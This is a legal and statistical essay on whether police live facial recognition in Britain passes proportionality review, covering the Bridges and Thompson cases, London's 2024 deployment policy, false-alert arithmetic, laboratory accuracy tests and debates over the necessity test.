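South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition in 2017. The Court of Appeal noted in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force may have scanned about 500,000 faces in around 50 deployments. The software gave each comparison a similarity score, and an officer checked any face that scored above a set threshold.

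Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that the cameras had filmed him twice. On 21 December 2017 a police van stood in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, from 8 am to 4 pm. Its watchlists had 919 names: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The software reported ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018 the police used the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition where protesters had previously caused damage and made bomb hoax calls. They found one person on the watchlist, who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier, and arrested nobody. Bridges was not on any of the lists, and no officer spoke to him.

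Two High Court judges ruled for the police in 2019. They held that the scanning interfered with private life because it turned each face into data that identifies one person, even though the software deleted that data almost at once if it found no match. But they thought the Data Protection Act 2018, a government code of practice on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies were together clear enough. They then applied the four questions from *Bank Mellat* and found both deployments proportionate.

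The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on legality in August 2020. It placed live facial recognition between the DNA database in *S. and Marper* and an ordinary police file of notes and photographs. The technology was new and automatic, used sensitive data, and captured large numbers of people of no interest to the police. The court found that the rules left two questions too open for a measure of that kind.

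One question was who could go on a watchlist. The force's documents named suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, categories an outsider could check. But they also named "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested an officer. The other question was where the police could put the cameras. The force could produce only a statement that it had deployed at all types of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, which placed no limit on where it could deploy next.

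The judges did not tell the police what the rules should be. They suggested that a good answer to "who" might also settle "where", because the police would usually go where they had reason to believe people on the list would be. They called the automatic deletion of unmatched faces crucial and wanted the rules to require it. They also ruled that the force had not met its duty to check the software for bias.

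The Court of Appeal had already found the use unlawful, so it did not need to consider proportionality, but it had heard full argument on it and gave its view. Bridges accepted that the police had a legitimate aim and that the cameras served it, and his lawyers made no submissions on necessity. They argued only that the 2019 judges had got the balance wrong. The court disagreed. It called the effect on Bridges negligible and declined to add up the equally small effects on everyone else.

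That view did not decide the case, so it does not bind later judges, and it concerned two days in Cardiff with watchlists of fewer than a thousand names. But the judges in the London case took it into account in deciding how intrusive the technology was.

### A false match near London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime, walked past the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge. The cameras' software matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother because he had breached bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm (Holgate and Farbey, 2026, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*). Officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.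 They let him go after checking the records on his brother and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone.

Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who said she stayed away from protests where the police used the cameras. The force was already reviewing its policy and accepted that parts of it were unclear and might look more permissive than intended. A new policy took effect on 11 September 2024. The police paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their challenge to the old policy and challenged the new one instead, so no court ruled on the policy in force when officers stopped him.

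### What the 2024 policy allows

The new policy permits live facial recognition for three uses only.

- *Hotspots.* The police may look for people on a watchlist in small areas with high or fast-rising crime, or in places where missing people are likely to be.
- *Protective security.* They may use the cameras to guard critical infrastructure, or at a public event if they have intelligence of a likely threat to safety. They did so at Heathrow Airport and at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025.
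- *Specific intelligence.* They may use the cameras where they have information that a particular person who qualifies for a watchlist is likely to be.

To find crime hotspots, the police divide London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. They score each hexagon by the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did, and the number of days on which they happened. They also take account of neighbouring hexagons, so that the exact position of a boundary has little effect. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Every command therefore has hotspots, however little crime it has.

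For each crime hotspot, the police identify the main types of offence committed there. Officers may then put five groups on the watchlist:

- people whom the local command suspects of those types of offence
- suspects in serious crimes
- people wanted by the courts
- people under certain court orders connected with those types of offence
- offenders whom several agencies supervise together to protect the public

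The police can choose from offence types that include terrorism and sexual offences, but also theft, damage to property and immigration offences. In the first eight months of the policy, the average watchlist had 15,537 names, about seventeen times as many as in Queen Street.

An officer who wants to use the cameras has to apply in writing to an authorising officer, who must refuse unless the deployment is proportionate. The authorising officer must decide whether the cameras are likely to achieve the policing objective, whether a less intrusive method could achieve it, and whether the deployment strikes a fair balance. These questions closely resemble the last three steps of the test. The police normally also have to announce the deployment in advance and put up signs.

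### Why the policy passed

The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The claimants argued that the policy still let officers choose almost any crowded place in London. They objected in particular to letting officers use "operational experience" to identify hotspots. The judges read this phrase as the force's collective knowledge of policing London, applied to a specific question about crime rates. They contrasted it with an earlier British stop-and-search power, which the European Court of Human Rights had condemned because an officer could use it on a hunch.

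The judges also held that the rules on why, who and where work together. The offences common in a hotspot determine some of the names on its watchlist, so the list is connected to the place. The police conceded that the other names, such as people wanted by the courts, had no such connection. The judges thought that the limited uses and the duty to assess proportionality gave enough protection against arbitrary decisions in those cases. The link between list and place is looser than the Court of Appeal seemed to expect in 2020, when it suggested that the police would go where they believed the people on the list to be. In London, the police choose hotspots from crime figures and do not need a reason to think that a particular person will walk by.

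The claimants' expert first estimated that the police could place cameras in 85 per cent of London and then, counting only roads and paths, in 62 per cent. The police replied that hotspots covered 25 per cent of the city, and that the parts of those hotspots where cameras could stand covered 7.6 per cent. The judges refused to admit the expert's reports because the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether its rules are clear. They seem right that the figures were irrelevant to the ground the claimants had chosen. But the area covered would matter a great deal in a challenge based on necessity or balancing, where a court asks whether the police could manage with fewer places.

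### What the judges were not asked

The claimants' barrister told the court that the claim raised no issue of proportionality. The judges therefore did not decide whether London needs live facial recognition, whether a shorter watchlist would work as well, or whether the arrests justify the scanning. They stressed in the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology as a policing tool. The claimants may have thought proportionality would be hard to win on after the Court of Appeal had called the effect on a passer-by negligible.

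The judges came close to a view on proportionality in one part of their reasoning, where they said that once a watchlist can find some people, adding other names intrudes no further on innocent passers-by. Test results in the same judgment make this doubtful. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software at an earlier setting, a list of 1,000 names produced a false alert for about one face in 60,000, and a list of 10,000 names for about one in 6,000. The police have since raised the matching threshold, which makes false alerts rarer, but a longer list should still produce more of them because it contains more people whom a stranger might resemble.

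By May 2026 Thompson had indicated that he intended to appeal. William Page, a legal academic who reported this on the media law blog Inforrm, thinks the policy's legality rests on an incomplete analysis until courts or legislators address the omitted questions. The government had closed a consultation on new legislation two months before the judgment, and Page expects the police victory to influence the government's proposals.

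### Two wordings of one aim

States rarely fail the first step, legitimate aim, but in the database cases the wording of the aim determined which alternatives judges later compared. The wording also affects suitability and balancing. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a city's police scan one million passers-by, of whom 100 are on a watchlist. Twenty are wanted for robbery in the district where the cameras are, and the other eighty are wanted for different offences elsewhere.

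If the police say that their aim is to "prevent crime", the cameras pass the suitability step as soon as they lead to one arrest. They may pass even without an arrest, since the sight of the van could deter a thief. No alternative is likely to rule out the cameras at the necessity step, because the police can always name some benefit that it lacks. For example, officers could look for the twenty robbery suspects at their last known addresses, but this would do nothing about the other eighty or about passing thieves. At the balancing step, the police can also try to count all the harm that crime does in the city as a reason for the cameras.

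If the aim is instead to "find people wanted for robbery in this district", judges can ask how many of the twenty the cameras found. If home visits and ordinary patrols would find fifteen of them, the cameras can add at most five, and the police have to explain why finding those five justifies scanning a million people. The other eighty names do not belong on the list unless the police can justify them with a separate aim.

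The broad wording makes it very hard for the police to fail at suitability or necessity, so almost everything depends on the balancing step, where judges have the least to guide them. The police could still lose at that step, because on Lord Reed's approach the importance of an aim counts only as far as the measure achieves it. They could also win under the narrow wording, since five violent robbers might be reason enough for a few days of scanning. But an aim such as "scan faces in this district for wanted robbers" would be too narrow, because it is circular in the way that Gautam Bhatia criticised in the Kenyan judgment.

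London's policy contains both kinds of aim. Its main purpose is to locate people on a watchlist, but it also says the cameras may help "to deter or disrupt criminality". The judges treated the main purpose as binding and said that an application to use the cameras would fail if it was not designed to locate people. This requirement limits how the cameras can be used, but it is less strict when the list has more than 15,000 names and covers offences from terrorism to criminal damage.

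### How an approved system drifts

Judges approve a system for a particular aim, but the cameras, software and trained staff remain available for others. The British police in *S. and Marper* collected DNA to connect a suspect with one crime and kept it to solve future ones. The purpose can drift without anyone deciding to change it, as people add names to a list or use the list in a new place.

There was some evidence of this in London. The claimants produced a police schedule showing watchlists of exactly the same size at different locations, and the judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain this. They went no further because the claim challenged only the policy's wording, not how officers applied it. Yet if officers build a list from the offences common in one hotspot and then use it in another, they remove the connection between names and place that the judges relied on.

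The judges also refused to consider what might follow from permanent cameras, such as those the police had recently installed in part of Croydon, south London, because they regarded that as speculation. Kenya's High Court was stricter when it struck down a power to collect DNA, even though the government had promised not to use the power. The Kenyan power was already in the statute, which made it easier to judge. Still, the London approach means someone has to bring a new case for each extension, after the police have spent money on it.

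Two months after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police said it would extend its use of live facial recognition, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). In November 2026 it began a six-month trial that gives 100 officers facial recognition on their mobile devices (Privacy International, 2026). The 2024 policy governs a dedicated camera system, so the trial is not evidence that the force has broken it. But the mobile devices need their own justification, because officers choose whom to scan with them, while the cameras scan everyone who passes.

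Legality offers some protection against drift. Lord Bingham, a former senior judge, counted the use of a power for a "purpose other than that for which the power was conferred" as a form of arbitrariness. If a policy names its purposes, an officer who goes beyond them breaks a rule that others can cite. But a police force that writes its own policy can also rewrite it. The system should therefore go through all four steps again, with fresh evidence, for any new purpose.

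### Do courts check safeguards when they should ask for reasons?

In *National Security as Exception*, the law scholars Duroy and Scheinin (2026) argue that judges have come to treat legality as a substitute for the rest of the test. They criticise the European Court of Human Rights, in particular its two 2021 judgments on bulk interception in the United Kingdom and Sweden. In bulk interception, intelligence agencies collect communications on a huge scale to look for threats they don't yet know about. The court accepted that this was valuable for national security and gave states a wide margin of appreciation, or discretion, in choosing it. It then set out eight matters that national law must regulate, such as the grounds for interception, who authorises it, how long agencies may keep the material, and who supervises them.

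None of the eight criteria tests whether interception finds people whom a narrower method would miss, so a state can pass by writing good rules for a measure that achieves little. To show that this danger is real, Duroy and Scheinin examine six successes that an official British review described in 2015. They conclude that in at least four, and possibly all six, the agencies had used bulk data to follow up a suspicion they already had. They also accuse the court of trusting western European governments while demanding practical proof from countries such as Russia and Hungary. They think this encourages states to legalise intrusive practices. They cite a French law of 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, that authorised software to analyse camera footage, though Toulouse had been using such software since 2016.

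The British police cases fit this charge only in part. The judges in *Bridges* did consider proportionality, and in the London case the claimants left it out. But the London judges counted the officers' duty to assess proportionality among the safeguards that made the policy lawful. The police therefore judge whether each deployment is necessary, and the court has confirmed only that the rules require them to do so. No judge will review their assessment unless someone challenges a particular deployment.

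There are still good reasons to check safeguards. National authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights under the Convention, and they know more than international judges about local threats. Judges can also tell whether a rule exists more easily than they can estimate how many attacks or robberies a system will prevent. These checks can find faults, as they did in 2021 when the European Court criticized both the British and the Swedish rules. A ruling on the rules also applies more widely than one on proportionality, since in *Bridges* the ruling on legality affected every later deployment under the same policies, while the view on proportionality covered two days in Cardiff. Written applications and logs also give a later court the material it needs to examine necessity.

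These are good reasons to check the rules first, but they do not justify stopping there, which Duroy and Scheinin object to. They accept that some targeted surveillance can pass a full proportionality test, and they want courts to measure what a system has achieved and compare that with the harm it does. For London, that would require a claim challenging the policy or a particular deployment as disproportionate, and figures on how many wanted people the cameras had found and how many of them the police would have found anyway.

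## Does the system achieve what it is for?

Suitability is usually the easiest of the four steps to pass. Courts often accept a small contribution to the aim on thin evidence, as they did with the frozen assets in *Shvidler* and the DNA database in *S. and Marper*. Judges have reason to be lenient, since governments often have to act before they know whether a policy will work, and a measure that helps only a little may still be worthwhile if it does little harm.

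For software that flags people, the minimum is easy to quantify. The people it flags must be more likely than people in general to be the ones the state is looking for. A fraud score that found wrong claims no more often than random selection would contribute nothing and should fail, but one that did slightly better would probably pass.

Officials who say a system "works" may mean different things. *Technical accuracy* is how often the system gets its immediate task right, such as judging whether two pictures show the same face. *Validity* is whether the output measures what officials say it measures. *Effect on the aim* is what changes because the state uses the system, such as the number of wanted people found. Cameras that recognise every face correctly will still find no wanted people on a street that none of them use.

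### Why a small error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts

In the city from the earlier example, whose numbers are illustrative, police scan one million passers-by, of whom 100 are on a watchlist. The software correctly flags 90 of those 100. If its false-alert rate, the share of people not on the list whom it flags, is 1 in 100,000, the other 999,900 people produce about 10 false alerts. Officers therefore receive about 100 alerts, of which 90 are correct. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90 per cent.

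If the false-alert rate is instead 1 in 1,000, the software still finds the same 90 people, but it also produces about 1,000 false alerts, and precision drops to about 8 per cent. Officers beside the van would approach the wrong person eleven times out of twelve, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise that the software treats 99.9 per cent of innocent passers-by correctly. This happens because the base rate, the share of people checked who are on the list, is only 1 in 10,000, so even a tiny error rate among everyone else can produce far more false alerts than correct ones.

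The odds that an alert is right equal the odds that a person picked at random is on the list, multiplied by the hit rate divided by the false-alert rate. In the city, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. With the better software, the multiplier is 0.9 divided by 0.00001, or 90,000, which gives odds of about 9 to 1 that an alert is right. With the worse software, the multiplier is 900 and the odds are about 9 to 100. A system with a multiplier of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so it would do no better than a lottery and should fail at suitability.

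The same calculation works for a welfare office, again with illustrative numbers. Of the office's 100,000 claims, 2,000 are wrong. A risk score flags 1,200 of the wrong claims and 9,800 of the correct ones, so the hit rate is 60 per cent, the false-alert rate is 10 per cent, and the multiplier is 6. About 11 per cent of the 11,000 flagged claims are wrong. If officials checked 11,000 claims at random, they would expect to find only 220 wrong ones, so checking the flagged claims finds more than five times as many.

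A court would easily find this score suitable for reducing overpayments, even though nearly nine out of ten people it flags have made a correct claim and it misses 800 wrong claims. Many of the wrong claims will be honest mistakes, so an official who treats a flag as a sign of fraud would be wrong even more often.

### Airline passengers

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a system in which most matches were wrong. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the national law on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold about travellers, such as itineraries and means of payment. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a police unit in each member state. The unit's software checks them against databases and preset criteria for suspicious travel patterns. An official must review every match before the unit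 passes it on.

The reviews gave the court a measure of the software's precision. Officials found that at least five out of every six people it picked out in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. The judges accepted that errors on this scale could limit the scheme's suitability, but did not think the errors made it unsuitable. The software had already contributed to the fight against terrorism and serious crime by helping to identify some passengers who posed a real risk. And because officials checked each match by hand, the wrong ones need not lead to any action against the passenger. The court said that the scheme's suitability essentially depended on this check working properly.

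Only one match in six was correct, but far fewer than one in six air passengers are terrorists or serious criminals, so the software did much better than random selection. At this step the judges did not ask how many of the suspects the police would have found without the software. They were stricter elsewhere in the ruling, reading the directive narrowly and confining the scheme to terrorism and to serious crime connected with air travel.

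They also excluded self-learning systems. The directive says that the criteria must be "pre-determined", and the court held that a system does not meet this requirement if it can change its criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. The judges added that it may be impossible to understand why such a program produced a match. The official's review would then have little purpose, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the match in court. The ruling interprets one directive and doesn't ban machine learning in general. It is also unclear whether it excludes a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because the model's criteria stay fixed but may be just as hard to explain.

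The ruling's weak point is its reliance on human checking. The European figures show that officials rejected many wrong matches, which is some evidence that they checked properly, but the figures don't show how many wrong matches officials accepted. American police have sometimes accepted them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although camera footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A state that relies on human review to make a weak system suitable should therefore test the reviewers, for example by slipping known false matches into their work and counting how many they catch.

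### Facial recognition in a controlled test

The best evidence on technical accuracy comes from tests in which the testers know who everyone is. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes one. The laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement, used video from five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, when 401 volunteers walked past the cameras among the crowd about ten times each. It ran the video through Corsight's software. To measure the hit rate, it put the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist with some 180,000 police custody images. To measure false alerts, it removed the volunteers' photographs, so that any match for a volunteer had to be an error.

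Raising the score threshold for an alert cuts false alerts but makes the system miss more people, so the laboratory reported both rates at several thresholds. It also scaled its false-alert rates down to a watchlist of 18,000, close to the size that London's police now use, assuming that a list one tenth as long produces one tenth as many false alerts.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alert rate, all volunteers (watchlist of 18,000) | False-alert rate, black women (watchlist of 18,000) | Equitable, in the laboratory's view? |
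|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | about 1 in 200 | No |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 375 | No |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | about 1 in 1,200 | Yes |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 3,000 | Yes |
| 63 | 83% | none observed | none observed | Yes |

At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software would find 89 of the 100 wanted people in the illustrative city and produce about 175 false alerts, a precision of about 34 per cent. Raising the threshold to 60 would lose two or three of the wanted people but cut the false alerts to about 50, raising precision to over 60 per cent. The software therefore has no single accuracy figure, and a police force has to say which threshold it will use, with how long a list and in what sort of crowd.

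The threshold also affects which groups trigger more false alerts. In the test, white women triggered none at any threshold in the table, and white men triggered them only at 45. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences between groups were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance alone, and black women had the highest rate. Police guidance suggests a false-alert rate below 1 in 1,000, which the software would not meet for black women at 50. At 55 and above, the laboratory found no significant difference between groups and called the software equitable.

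That finding rests on very few errors. At 55 there were seven false alerts, which fell on three people, a black woman, a black man and an Asian man. The group averages imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven, in about ten walks past the cameras. An average such as 1 in 5,700 hides how unevenly false alerts are spread. Most people will never trigger one, but someone who closely resembles a person on the list may trigger one about every second time they pass the cameras. With a shorter list, fewer people will closely resemble someone on it, but those who do will still be flagged repeatedly.

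The hit rate at 55 also varied by day and place, from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider range than between demographic groups. All five days were bright and sunny, and the testers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. The hit rate is probably lower in November rain with people who would rather avoid the police.

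The Metropolitan Police use different software from the Japanese company NEC, and the laboratory tested it in 2023. ID Tech reported that, at the setting the force then used, the hit rate was lower for black women, but the difference was not statistically significant. Older software can do worse. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office acknowledges bias in the program that British police use to search a national database of photographs after a crime. The government has asked the police inspectorate to investigate whether officers' checks protect people from this bias.

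### Facial recognition on London's streets

Figures from real deployments have the advantage of scale. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, with 10 false alerts and 962 arrests. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, notes that the same report gives totals of 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts. Precision was therefore above 99 per cent, and the false-alert rate was about 1 in 300,000. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert.

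The force has since published *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026), which lists its deployments from 6 January to 16 October 2026. The entries add up to about 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts, 17 confirmed false alerts and 1,500 arrests. The force marks about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, precision would still be about 98 per cent. These are excellent results for a search in which so few of the people scanned are on the list, and they undercut the old criticism that most matches are wrong.

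The false-alert rate is also far lower than the 1 in 6,000 the laboratory found in 2023, although the police now use longer lists. The higher threshold the police have since adopted must explain some of the gap. The make-up of the list may explain more, because the laboratory's list had equal numbers of men and women and of three ethnic groups, unlike a real list of suspects. Whatever the cause, the gap is a reason to prefer local figures to those from a supplier or laboratory.

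Street figures cannot show the hit rate, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without an alert. A force could raise its threshold until it had no false alerts and still miss half the people it wanted. A short record without false alerts is also weak evidence that the false-alert rate is low. Sussex Police said that their cameras were "100 percent" accurate after 180,000 faces and 61 alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Statistically, having no false alerts in 180,000 faces rules out only rates above about 1 in 60,000, which is five times London's rate.

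Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the London report were black. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force called the sample very small and said no imbalance was statistically significant. The claim about significance is hard to accept without knowing what the force compared. About one Londoner in seven is black. Even if a third of the people passing the cameras were black, chance alone would put eight or more black people among ten false alerts only about once in 300 times. One possible explanation is the watchlist, since the National Physical Laboratory points out that the make-up of a list affects who gets false alerts. If black people are over-represented on it, an innocent black passer-by has more people to be mistaken for. The cause would then be the list rather than the software, but the same people would still be stopped.

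### What a match or a score means

A correct match shows that the person on camera is the person on the watchlist, but not that they committed a crime or even that the entry is up to date. For facial recognition, the gap between what a match shows and what the police need to know is fairly small, because someone can check the person's identity within minutes, and a court or an officer has already decided, for reasons independent of the software, that the police should look for them.

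A much bigger problem with risk scores is that they may not measure the property officials attribute to them. Mukundan and colleagues call this a question of *construct validity*, one of three kinds of validity they distinguish. Suppose engineers train a welfare score on past cases in which investigators recovered money. The score then predicts which claims investigators will find fault with. That depends partly on whom they used to investigate and how hard they looked. If they mostly investigated single parents, the office has good records of single parents' mistakes and almost none of anyone else's. The score can reproduce those records accurately and still be a poor guide to which claims are wrong.

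*Internal validity* concerns whether the evidence supports the relationship that officials assert. People who move frequently may make more incorrect claims because they miss letters from the office. An official who infers dishonesty from this pattern goes beyond the evidence, even though the pattern does predict incorrect claims. The cause matters because a text message reminder might prevent errors that a fraud investigation would only punish.

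*External validity* concerns whether the evidence carries over to the people and place where officials will use the system. Precision often does not carry over. If the office in the example sold its score to a neighbouring office where only 0.2 per cent of claims were wrong, the same software, with the same hit rate and false-alert rate, would flag 120 wrong claims and 9,980 correct ones. Precision would fall from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent.

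Some predictions pass these checks. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and specialists can judge the same images independently. Few targets in public administration are as clear. "Wrong claim" is reasonably clear if officials check a random sample of claims, including some that the score did not flag. "Likely fraudster" is not clear, because it attributes a motive that the records don't measure.

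### Arrests and crime

The cameras plainly help to locate people on a watchlist, which is the main purpose in London's policy. The arrests include a man wanted by the courts since 2015 for harassing a woman, whom ordinary methods had evidently not found in almost ten years.

In the 2026 list, officers made an arrest after about half of the alerts and took no action after most of the others, partly because watchlists include people whom the police only want to check. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Checking on the other 27 may be useful supervision, but a force that counts those stops as successes should say that supervision is one of its aims.

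Two trials of similar scale show that technical accuracy is a poor guide to results. The Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that they scanned 470,000 faces with one false alert and made more than 170 arrests. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces in a London trial that cost £320,000. They also had one false match, but made no arrests directly from facial recognition (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). Under the usual approach, the railway trial would have passed the suitability step before it began, because it might well have found someone. Once it had finished, the police would need a new reason to expect a different result.

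If the aim is to reduce crime, arrests are only indirect evidence. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls by 21 per cent. The cameras may have caused some of this, but the announcement compares the area only with its own past, so the fall could have other causes. Crime may have fallen across London. The police chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and unusually high rates tend to fall again on their own. The pilot also put extra officers on the street to respond to alerts, and they might have deterred thieves without any cameras.

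*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) followed 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in violence where police adopted facial recognition with changes elsewhere. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after figure, but cities choose when to adopt, and those that buy new software may be improving their policing in other ways at the same time. American police have also mainly used the software to search stored photographs after a crime, so the findings are weak support for scanning crowds.

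London's police could produce stronger evidence. The force already ranks small areas by crime and moves its vans between them several times a week. If it randomly assigned hotspots to receive a van, the same number of officers without a van, or neither, it could separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of the officers within a year or two.

### Should courts ask for more?

Mukundan and colleagues would make institutions justify each claim they use against people. In a Validity Case, the institution states the claim, sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it, and says where it applies. If the justification fails, the institution must narrow the use, withdraw the claim or review the decisions it affected. Benefits shown independently of the claim would still count in a proportionality review. Suppose a trial showed that a welfare office recovered more money by using a score.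 The savings would count even if nobody could say what the score measured, but the office could not call the people flagged probable fraudsters.

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), written for the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, recommends regular audits of public AI systems and sunset clauses for those that pose a high risk to human rights. A sunset clause ends an approval on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The state could then start using a system on a plausible case that it will work, but would have to show results to renew the approval. Duroy and Scheinin's demand that courts measure what surveillance has achieved would fit well with such a deadline.

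There are serious arguments against a stricter standard. Much of the evidence can only come from using a system, so a court that required it in advance would prevent anyone from gathering it. Small effects are also very hard to detect. If a district has 100 robberies a year, chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about ten, so nobody could tell a real 10 per cent reduction from luck. Detecting such a reduction reliably would take about 1,500 robberies in each of the groups compared. Terrorism is too rare for the numbers ever to be large enough, and a rule that required statistical proof would prohibit every measure against rare disasters, including sensible ones.

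Elected legislators may reasonably want to try things that experts doubt, and judges are not well trained to settle disputes about research design. Targets can also mislead. If courts measured success by arrests, a police force could improve its figures by adding minor offenders who are easy to find. A stricter suitability step may also be unnecessary, because Lord Reed's version of balancing already gives less weight to an aim that the measure barely serves.

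The last of these objections seems right about how strict the suitability test should be. A stricter test would only bring forward the argument about value from the balancing stage, where judges can weigh the contribution against the harm. But Lord Reed's discount works only if somebody has estimated the contribution, so a court that has accepted "some contribution" without figures cannot apply it. The test can therefore stay easy to pass as long as the state, which has to justify the measure, produces its figures at this step. For a system that flags people, those are the hit rate, the false-alert rate for each group, the precision expected at the local base rate, and a comparison with what happens without the system. A police force that does not have these figures yet could still begin under a time-limited approval if it decides, before installing the cameras, how it will make the comparison.

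## Would something less intrusive do as well?

The necessity step compares how far a measure and its alternatives intrude on the right and how well they serve the aim. In the strict form of the test, a measure fails only if some alternative intrudes less and is equally effective. Most measures pass because a less intrusive alternative is nearly always slightly less effective.

Suppose the police in the illustrative city have three options, again with invented numbers. With a watchlist of 10,000 names, the cameras find 90 of the 100 listed people who walk past. With a list of 1,000 serious suspects, they find 30. Extra officers without cameras find 20. Neither alternative finds 90, so the long list passes the strict test, and it would still pass if the short list found 89.

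The result changes if the police keep their footage for 31 days. Officers respond to an alert within minutes, so they would find the same 90 people if they deleted the footage after one day. One-day storage is less intrusive and works as well, so the 31-day version fails. The police might want older footage to investigate later crimes, but that is a different aim, which they would have to justify separately.

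The strict test is therefore good at identifying needless intrusions. Robert Alexy, the German legal philosopher whose theoretical defence of the test is the best known, described it as a ban on "unnecessary sacrifices" of rights. Judges can apply it without deciding whether finding a robber matters more than a passer-by's privacy, because they never have to trade one for the other.

### Too strict and too weak

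Bilchitz (2014) argues in *Necessity and proportionality* that the strict wording fails in two opposite ways. One is that, taken literally, it would let judges strike down almost any law, since someone can usually think of a slightly milder one. For example, Germany's Constitutional Court thought the state was plainly justified in making tobacco companies print health warnings on cigarette packets. But the state could have made the companies pay for a public advertising campaign instead, which might have worked better and left their packets unchanged. Even if judges accepted the warnings, a company could still ask whether smaller ones would do.

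Judges don't want to strike down as many laws as a strict necessity test would require, so they keep its wording but accept thin evidence, presume that legislators were right, or defer to the government on whether a milder measure would work. Bilchitz objects that this deference lets the body whose measure is under challenge decide whether that measure is necessary.

The opposite failure comes from taking "equally effective" literally. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, holds that an alternative may differ from the state's measure only in limiting the right less, so one that costs more does not qualify. In *Beit Sourik* (2004), Palestinian villagers challenged the route of Israel's separation barrier and proposed others. The judges accepted the army's view that the other routes gave less security, so the army's route passed the necessity step. It failed at balancing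 because the harm to the villagers was out of proportion.

Other judges have read "equally" more loosely. Germany once banned sweets made mainly of puffed rice and cocoa powder, so that nobody would mistake them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court held that a label would protect shoppers equally well, which can't be literally true, since some shoppers never read labels. Bilchitz worries that courts will read such a flexible word strictly when they want to save a measure and loosely when they want to strike one down.

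### Bilchitz's way of comparing alternatives

Bilchitz would replace the strict test with four steps.

1. List the feasible alternatives and say openly what makes an alternative feasible.
2. Work out how well each one serves the aim, and keep those that serve it in a "real and substantial manner", a phrase he takes from the Supreme Court of Canada.
3. Work out, at least roughly, how far each one intrudes on the right.
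4. Compare them overall, and ask whether the state's measure is the best once both effectiveness and intrusion count.

In the city, the result depends first on the aim. If the 1,000 serious suspects are also on the long list, both lists find the same 30 of them. If the police say they are looking for serious suspects, they therefore gain nothing from the other 9,000 names, and the long list fails even the strict test. If the aim is to find anyone wanted, the long list finds 60 more people, all wanted for lesser offences. The police would have to explain why finding them justifies 9,000 more entries and, if false alerts rise in proportion to the list, about ten false alerts instead of one.

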